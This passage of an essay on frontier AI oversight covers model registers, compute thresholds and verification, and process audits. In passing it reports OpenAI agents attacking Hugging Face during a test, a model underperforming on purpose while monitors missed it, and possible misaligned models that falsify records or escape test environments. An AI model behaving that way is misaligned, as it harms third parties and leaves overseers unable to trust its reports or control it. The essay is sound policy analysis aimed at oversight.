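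This argument is about who should answer to the regulator, and it still allows for model tests. The company would have to report which dangerous capabilities it had found and how it had looked for them. The advantage is that the regulator could start asking questions before anyone had agreed on what to measure. Whether an auditor can judge the answers is a separate question.

The proposal's largest gap is that it leaves out companies below the billion-dollar spending threshold. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the biggest companies would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead covers any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That boundary would track capability more closely than spending does, but applying it requires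 testing the model.

### Making models visible to the state

A government can't apply any of these rules to a developer or model it doesn't know about. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) therefore argues for a national register of frontier models. Hadfield takes the idea of legibility from James Scott, who wrote about how early states mapped land and imposed surnames to collect taxes. The United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices, but has no register specifically for AI.

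Hadfield first made the proposal in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country. For each model, it would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, which tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any of the tests.

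Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check the register, just as employers do for failing to check that a worker has the legal right to work. Buyers would therefore do much of the enforcement. If one developer disclosed a danger that other developers had not yet looked for, the government could quickly halt deployment of their models by suspending the registrations.

Hadfield wants the register partly because nobody knows how dangerous the models are. Officials would learn from the disclosures and could propose better rules later. But a register of models needs a way to decide what counts as a new model, a difficulty Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Buyers also can't look up a model in the register if nobody is selling it. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so there was no customer to check the register.

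### Why chips are easier to watch

Registers and spending figures depend on what companies declare, but chips are physical objects that other people make, sell and supply with electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases its case for compute governance on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because training or running the largest models often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Such a data centre would be harder for a company to hide than a dataset.

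AI chips are excludable, meaning that a particular person or company can be prevented from getting them. A chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy a leaked method or set of weights at almost no cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving the latest chips only to developers who accept oversight, to get companies to cooperate.

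Computing power can be measured because people can count chips and know how fast they run. An American executive order of 2023, since repealed, applied to clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Real clusters run slower, and working out what they have done is harder than this sum suggests, but the quality of data and the cleverness of an algorithm have no comparable unit.

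The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. A small number of companies design the chips, manufacture them, or make the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns, and none can expand production quickly. A handful of suppliers can therefore tell a government a lot about who is buying chips.

Overseers can learn about a model from its compute because compute has been closely related to what models can do. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the amount used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Researchers also found scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could use these formulas to predict from a new model's inputs roughly how large an advance it would be.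 Such a prediction can be made earlier than any test of the finished model.

But o1 showed that developers could improve a model in ways its original training compute did not reflect. Even a good forecast of a model's ability does not predict whether it will try to escape its test environment.

Kapoor and Narayanan also dispute the premise about physical inputs. Governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. AI, they say, has no equivalent bottleneck, since its core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. This contradicts the case for compute governance, but the two sides may be thinking of different developers. A company trying to train the world's best model this year probably needs a conspicuous number of chips. A company satisfied with last year's abilities needs fewer,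 and one that downloads somebody else's model needs fewer still. If so, compute would be good evidence of who is at the frontier, but not of who could do harm.

Overseers also don't measure everything they could. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), European, American and British rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that governing compute could itself introduce new risks to society, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to need increasingly draconian measures as training becomes cheaper.

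### Deciding what to test

Even if many of these criticisms are right, outside signals can still help decide which models to test. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* describes compute as a useful proxy for choosing which systems should face extra evaluations before release. The choice matters because testers are scarce and can have little time with a model, as when SecureBio had only four days with Astra.

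The earlier example with invented figures shows how much this could help. Safety staff complained about 125 of the 1,000 systems, including 30 of the 50 bad ones. Suppose the overseer can test only 125 systems. Testing the ones with complaints would cover 30 of the bad systems, compared with about 6 if it chose at random. Although most of the complaints are false alarms, using them would let testers examine almost five times as many bad systems with the same number of tests.

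However, the other 20 bad systems go untested. They might well include a dangerous model that a small, quiet company built with modest compute. The overseer should probably reserve some tests for systems that nobody has complained about, especially once developers learn what attracts attention.

Outside signals can also reveal problems with a test. If a developer presents test results from March but kept training the model on its chips until May, the evaluators tested an earlier version than the one it is about to release. If a model never exceeds its permissions in the laboratory but several customers report that it does, the laboratory test is probably missing something. These checks are most useful when the outside evidence comes from people who don't work for the developer, because they are less likely to share its mistakes or its reasons for hiding them.

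### Banks, aircraft and products that mislead

The comparisons with other industries share a weakness. Regulators of banks and factories are used to companies that lie to them, but much less used to a product that might mislead the company too. A turbine does not run more smoothly because it is being inspected. Volkswagen's cars did behave better in the laboratory, but people at the company had written the software that made them do it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the company's own monitors missed it. If a model did this without being told to, the developer might know no more than the regulator.

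*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in AI policy. Many policy tools date from when regulators mostly worried about systems built for one task, and they are based on assumptions about what an AI system is like.

Aviation is a particularly awkward model for oversight that avoids looking inside the system. Before approving an aircraft, regulators typically want a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is acceptably safe for a particular use. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers develop this case by tracing how faults in the parts could combine to cause harm, which requires seeing the design. Hadfield adds that a regulator can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and can use public physics and chemistry to understand the result. The methods behind the leading AI models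 are secret, and there is no comparable science for them.

Safety engineers also worry about common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several safeguards at once. A misaligned model could cause such a failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a misaligned model to create new models and monitor the company's security. If that model also wrote the records on which the company based its disclosures, the records could be consistent with one another but wrong.

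Banking is the closest comparison, because banks employ people who might deceive them, and regulators expect banks to plan for that. A bank can require two people to approve a payment, for example. But two copies of the same model may make the same choice for the same reason, and a model can't be imprisoned for dishonesty as a banker can.

This objection applies to some proposals more than others. An email filter can block a malicious link whether a criminal or a misaligned model sent it, and a data centre needs electricity whether or not its models are aligned. The objection is stronger against company disclosures, particularly those about internal deployment, where the developer may be relying on the model's reports about its own work.

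## Does counting computing power show what is being built?

An overseer can estimate how much computing power went into a model by starting from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. The design figures usually come from the developer. The developer would find it harder to falsify an estimate based on the chips, because other companies also have records of them.

### Two ways to count

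A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model tries to predict each token from the ones before it. This takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter (another word for a weight). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, in which case P counts only the active ones. For a model with a trillion active parameters (10¹²) and 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10¹³), C is about 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

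The estimate from the chips is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the most operations each can do in a second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieve in practice. U is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁵. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they do about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

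The European Commission applies both formulas to eight small, unnamed models in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For another, the Commission took the 370,000 hours of H100 time in the developer's documentation, assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40%, the estimate would have been 5.2 × 10²³. Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, so it is usually the weakest part of an estimate based on chips.

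### When the figures disagree

Suppose the two large examples concern the same company. It declares a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its supplier's records show that the company had 100,000 H100s for 100 days. The difference is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train another model almost as large, so the overseer should ask about it.

The company may have an innocent explanation. If its chips achieved only 21% utilisation, there is no gap. It may also have used some of them to serve customers, or repeated part of the run after a hardware failure. The Commission's rules let developers leave out compute used for testing, exploratory research and experiments whose results they discard, so even an honest developer's chips will have done more work than it declares.

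The uncertainties are large enough to cover the whole difference. The Commission accepts a figure if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, so if a developer declares 1.8 × 10²⁶, the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10²⁶. If the overseer thinks utilisation was between 20% and 50%, its own estimate runs from 1.7 to 4.3 × 10²⁶, which overlaps the developer's range. A twofold gap is probably common among honest developers, so its likelihood ratio can't be very high. A tenfold gap would be much harder to explain.

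An overseer could narrow this down by asking for utilisation logs and a list of the jobs that ran. This would mean relying on the company's records again, but detailed records that have to match the electricity bill are harder to invent than a single number.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

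Compute is useful because the developer can estimate it before training begins. Under the guidelines, a company that expects to cross the 10²⁵ threshold must tell the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated it. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the company may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The guidelines require the company to prove this, however, and do not let it avoid classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break these rules, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

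California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers a company once it has started training such a model, though some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

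The EU also counts later training by the same developer and almost everything else that improves the model. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on only the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are public.

But the EU is more lenient when another company modifies a model. That company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is almost 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the threshold for systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

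The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and many more models now cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising it.

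Whether the computing threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the leading companies has to rise as they spend more, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training gets cheaper. The EU's law leans towards the first purpose, since it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. California's legislators also chose to target the leading companies, but they wrote into the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need more legislation.

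### Checking the figures from outside

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered. Several outside checks could help, including some already in use and others that are still mainly proposals.

Sellers and customs offices keep records of chip sales. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, as many as in the worked example. Trade data can therefore expose a large hidden purchase, though perhaps only after the chips have arrived. Because chips can be smuggled, an overseer can't treat a list of official sales as a full list of who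 has them.

A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives an example based on Nvidia's forecast that the next model will need 400,000 chips. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 140 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add half as much again. That comes to 2.9 kilowatts a chip, or 1.2 gigawatts for all 400,000. By the same calculation, a site with a 290-megawatt supply could run about 100,000 of these chips, so a company that claims to have 20,000 there should be able to explain the other 230 megawatts. But chips also draw power when they answer customers' questions, so the amount of power used doesn't show that they are training a model.

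Satellite images can show data centres. Epoch AI looks for them in these images and in news reports, then uses the images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, AI computing capacity and cost, as its *Methodology* explains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as a useful independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy and completeness.

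This system already works, and outsiders run it without anyone's permission, so it is the strongest evidence that compute accounting is practical. It can also give early warning, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and an observer can watch most of that process. But the estimate of computing capacity depends on assumptions about which chips are inside. The method also works better for giant new sites than for chips spread across ten ordinary buildings, and pictures of a roof don't show which jobs the chips are running.

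Cloud companies know more, because they rent chips to developers and bill them for the time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could oversee models after training, describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Under it, the United States would require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. Billing records would then show which customer ran how many chips, and for how long. These records would help less with a developer that owns its data centres.

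Location verification would show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. One approach is to time the chip's replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The reply has to use a secret key that only that chip holds, or a different machine could answer for it. This method can't locate a smuggled chip that never connects to the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats location as one of its main policy goals, and separately proposes ways to check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run.

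A verifier could also check a company's record of a training run by repeating a small part of the run. The company would hand over two copies of the model saved a short time apart, along with the data and code it used in between. The verifier would start from the earlier copy, repeat the training steps and check whether the result matched the later copy. For the 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, repeating a thousandth of the work would take 1,000 H100s about five days at 40% utilisation. The verifier would handle the model's weights but would not have to understand them or test the model.

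A matching sample shows that the company did the training it declared, but not that it did no other training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of verification, therefore calls for declarations to be complete as well as correct. The verifier might have to check what a company says about training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI uses of its chips, since any of these could be a cover for a secret run. The paper notes that companies are less sensitive about declaring which chips they own than what they use them for, so an overseer may get a reliable chip count well before reliable workload records.

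Both 2025 works describe what a verification system could do, but neither documents one in operation. A developer could let several outside teams estimate its chips, power and training compute, then compare their estimates with its own logs. In a harder trial, it could hide a training run among its ordinary work and see whether the teams noticed.

### From computing power to ability

Even a perfect count of computing power would be useful only if compute indicated what a model can do. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token, from its training compute, and loss tends to fall as abilities improve. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted from their training, so an overseer could forecast the loss correctly and still miss a dangerous ability.

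The predictions also work best for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and this stage may be running short of material. According to the same essay, the world's stock of text is an estimated 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were using around 15 trillion in early 2025. Developers have increasingly looked elsewhere for improvement.

One of these is reinforcement learning. Both laws count the compute it uses, but the 6 × P × D formula misses much of that compute if D includes only the text from pretraining. The total also doesn't show what the developer rewarded. A developer could spend 10²⁵ FLOP on mathematics problems or on hacking exercises, and the overseer would see the same number.

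Distillation creates a larger loophole. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. The EU lets the student's developer leave the teacher's training compute out of the count.

Suppose the teacher is the model in the example, which took 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Each token takes about two operations per parameter of the teacher, so generating the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the student on that text and nine trillion other tokens takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's developer declares a total of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The student would usually be weaker than its teacher, but probably stronger than another model with the same declared compute.

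### Compute after training

Thresholds on training compute also leave out inference compute, the computing power used when people run the model. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari reviews the European and British rules and the repealed American order, and finds that none places any obligation on inference compute. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might, by reasoning for longer or trying repeatedly, do a task that would take a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to answer in one pass. He gives no measurement to support this hundredfold saving in training compute, and it would surely vary from task to task.

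A single user's extra compute is too small for an overseer to notice. A model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. A thousand attempts take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model. One H100 could do this in 14 hours at 40% utilisation.

At a large enough scale, though, inference is as visible as training. A million copies of this model, each writing 50 tokens a second, would need about 250,000 H100s at the same utilisation, and more in practice because chips are usually less efficient at this kind of work. Smaller models would need far fewer chips. Stewart reports that Epoch AI's upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future assumes that they run on cheap models. A chip count therefore gives an overseer a rough limit on how many agents a company could run, if the overseer roughly knows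 the model's size.

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. He judged that the technology behind fifteen of them was already in commercial use at a major company. A second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed with him exactly on five, so the ratings are partly subjective. They also cover only whether the technology exists, not whether it would stop anyone. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Cloud companies would struggle to apply identity checks to inference, because a large training job has one conspicuous customer, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Inspecting those requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than inspecting a training job does.

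Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine, as the Leverhulme Centre does.

### The falling price of an ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a margin of error from roughly 1.8 to 5.3. Some more recent estimates of the yearly factor are several times higher.

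The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling, and faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to an Epoch AI report that Stewart describes. But cheaper chips and competition lower prices too, so prices can't show how much of the drop came from better training methods.

The rate matters a lot for a fixed threshold. Suppose some ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. The table shows how much it would take later, at a slow rate and a fast one.

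| Years from now | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | If efficiency improves 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² |

At the slow rate, the compute needed to train the ability falls below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after a little more than two years. After three years, a company with 1,000 H100s could do the training in about three and a half months, and an overseer with good records of chip sales would still have some chance of noticing a project that size. At the fast rate, the compute needed falls below the threshold after about ten months. After three years, eight H100s, which fit in one server, could do the training in about three months. The compute would be below even the 10²³ threshold that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, and an overseer could not detect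 the training from satellite images or electricity use.

Both columns assume that better methods spread to everyone, which may be too pessimistic. A small company might not know how the leaders achieved their savings, though it could learn a lot from published research, departing staff or a downloaded model.

An overseer can also use these rates to estimate how soon other developers will match a new ability after the first one reaches it. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be about four years behind at the slow rate and about 20 months behind at the fast one. The overseer could use that time to protect hospitals and power grids, or to write better rules. To plan for this, it would need to know which rate is closer to the truth. Researchers could find out by training models with old and new methods until they reached the same scores, then comparing the FLOP each used,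 though this would be expensive for methods that only help in very large models.

### Missing figures for the newest models

The link between compute and ability is hard to check in the models that matter most, because there seem to be no good public estimates of training compute for the closed-weight frontier models of 2026. Infobae reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, but it doesn't give a FLOP figure, the utilisation, or a source for the number of days.

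The hardware formula can still give a rough estimate. If each chip could do between 1 × 10¹⁵ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation was between 30% and 50%, Astra took between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That whole range is above California's threshold, so the law clearly applies if the press figures are right. But the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so the range is far too wide to show whether Astra got its abilities from more compute, better methods or more reinforcement learning.

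The Commission may be in a better position to find out. Developers who cross the threshold have to notify it of their compute and evaluate their models. With figures for a few dozen models, it could see how well compute and training date together predict the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the predictions were good, it could safely reserve its testers for the models with the most compute. If small models often did as well as large ones, it would need another way to choose what to test.

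No such comparison would show what a model tends to do with its abilities. A developer could train a model twice on the same chips for the same number of days, rewarding it for admitting its mistakes in one run and for hiding them in the other. The FLOP count, electricity bill and satellite pictures would be the same. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chips running them probably looked about as busy as they would during any large evaluation. Workload records could have shown an overseer that an evaluation was running and who was running it, but someone would have had to look at the agents' actions to find out what they were doing.

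## Can an auditor judge a developer without judging its model?

A process auditor could have learned from OpenAI's records and staff who approved the evaluation in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, what the agents had permission to do, and what people did after each alarm. A chip count would not show any of this, and the auditor would not have to run the agents again to learn it. It is less clear whether an overseer could conclude from good answers that the company's models were safe.

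### From scope to follow-up

Suppose a regulator wants to check a developer's claim that nobody can copy the weights of an unreleased model without permission from two managers. The auditor first settles the scope, which might be every unreleased model of the past year. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends looking at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. It lists four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, social harms such as addiction to AI, and poor information security, which is the risk that the claim about weights concerns.

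The auditor then requests documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information an auditor might want into four types. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and safeguard designs. Operational information includes incident records and staff interviews, and technical information includes logs, code and test results. In this example, the auditor needs the policy on copying weights, the list of managers who can permit it, and the log of every copy.

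Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out. An engineer might mention that when a training run crashes at night, everyone uses a shared account to restart it. The auditor would then look for that account in the log.

A large company may have thousands of copies in its log, so the auditor checks a random sample. If 2% of the copies lacked permission, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 64% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 95% of the time. The auditor should draw the sample from the log of copies rather than the file of permissions, because a copy that nobody approved would not be in that file. Major releases are few enough that the auditor can examine every one instead of sampling.

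During an inspection, the auditor watches the safeguards work. For example, an engineer without access to the protected store might try to copy a dummy file from it, which tests the access controls but not the model.

The auditor then writes up the findings, and the company can correct factual errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the board, executives and sometimes regulators see the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Finally, someone at the company takes responsibility for fixing each problem, and the auditor later checks a new sample.

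Companies can also do much of this themselves. An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board, which gives the auditor some independence from the managers under review. Internal auditors can usually see more than outsiders, but an overseer has more reason to doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues discuss a compromise in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists.

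They divide what an audit examines into three layers and rate each by its cost and by how quickly the findings go out of date. Most of the work on the lower two rows of this table needs no model testing.

| Layer | What the auditor checks | Model testing needed? | Cost | Findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether filters reliably block harmful answers | Yes, or a review of someone else's tests | High | Quickly |
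| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of weights, response to incidents | Mostly no | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how warnings reach the board | No | Low | Slowest |

Governance findings stay valid longest because companies rarely change who has authority over what, whereas a new jailbreak can make a model test obsolete overnight. But Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could still be too slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and having each finding expire once its assumptions no longer hold.

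### Reconstructing a release

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes that overseers ask a company to reconstruct a single decision from its records. The company would have a limited time to produce a file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The proposal's example is a safety complaint that an AI tool wrongly treated as low priority, but the method could also work for a decision to release a model.

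Suppose an auditor picks an AI coding agent that a company released on 12 May and gives the company 72 hours to produce the file. The Regulatory Review suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of decision, but a release may need longer. The file has to contain four kinds of record.

The first is a timeline showing that the product team requested the release on 6 May, the safety team sent its report on 8 May, and an executive approved the release on 11 May.

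The second identifies the version of the model that was running, its instructions and the filter meant to block requests for malicious code. On the day of release, the company was using version 8 of the filter.

The third traces the evidence behind the decision. The executive relied on the safety report's statement that the filter had blocked 98% of attacks. The auditor follows this figure back to a test on 2 May, which used version 7.

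The fourth shows who was responsible, what they checked and what changed afterwards. An engineer replaced version 7 on 10 May because it was refusing too many harmless requests. The company can't find a record of anyone approving the change.

The auditor now knows that the executive approved the release because of a test of a different filter. Version 8 could well be better than the filter that was tested, but nobody at the company knew whether it was when they released the agent. The auditor could discover this problem without testing anything, though the company would have to test version 8 to fix it.

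If the company can't produce the file in time, The Regulatory Review would treat this as a sign of weak controls rather than proof of wrongdoing. The company would have to fix the gap and repeat the drill. A generous deadline makes the drill less useful because it gives staff time to write records that should already exist. The auditor can guard against this by comparing the file with timestamps that staff cannot edit.

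At least two decisions at OpenAI would suit this exercise. Its Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to trial testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. Zico Kolter, the committee member who testified, also said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests. An auditor with the records could find out what had worried the committee and whether the company fixed it before releasing the model.

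### Four levels of assurance

All this assumes that the records are mostly honest. To account for possible dishonesty, *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking meant to withstand deception.

- **AAL-1** represents the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
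- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. It is not feasible yet either.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That seems realistic, but it means that an overseer who suspects a developer of lying can't yet order the kind of audit that would settle the matter. The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which do this sort of work, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes it, so they have some interest in the answer.

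### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Dishonest auditors are a problem too. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many plants to have auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors had an obvious reason to keep their customers happy.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left 240 plants under the usual arrangement. The other 233 each had an auditor assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured pollution at some of the plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

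Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but according to the second measurements, 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

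This is strong evidence that an auditor's independence affects both the audit report and the company's behaviour. It doesn't show which part of the new arrangement mattered most, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and second measurements together.

Central payment would be easy to copy in AI. Companies could pay into a fund, and a regulator could choose the auditors. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations have the necessary skills and there are few frontier companies. Most of the auditors would also already know most of the companies.

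In Gujarat, technicians could check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. A second measurement would also work well for records, because another auditor could reconstruct some of the same releases and a regulator could compare the two reports. It would work less well for a judgment such as whether a company's safety tests were adequate, because two honest experts might disagree.

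*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several ways to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with companies and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, much as an American board supervises the firms that audit public companies. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

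### Does making companies plan change what they do?

Even an honest process audit is worth doing only if the processes matter. Many rules for AI developers are management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own risks and write a plan to reduce them. California's law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied this approach in factories. Fourteen American states had required plants to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, generally without requiring them to carry out the plans. In data on about 31,000 plants, those under these rules reduced their releases by nearly 30% more than the others and were more likely to adopt methods that prevented pollution at its source. The effect seemed to fade after about six years.

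Her study was not a randomised trial, so the states with these rules may have differed from the others in ways she could not fully account for. The plants also reported their own releases. The Gujarat findings are a reason to be cautious about such reports, although the American plants did not report through auditors like those in Gujarat.

The result still makes it plausible that mandatory planning would change how AI developers behave. A factory manager who has to list every use of a solvent may notice that some is wasted, and a developer that has to list everyone with access to its weights may notice that too many people have it. But factories released chemicals every day, and reducing those releases often saved money. A developer planning for a model's escape is guarding against something that may never have happened to it, and the precautions slow it down. Nobody can measure the reduction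 in risk the way they can measure pounds of chemicals.

### What the new laws require

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If "commission" means that each developer picks and pays its own auditor, Illinois will have repeated the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, and it will need other safeguards to make up for it.

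A compliance audit is also narrow, because it checks only whether a company has kept the promises in its safety framework. A company that promised little can keep every promise, and the auditor will find no violations.

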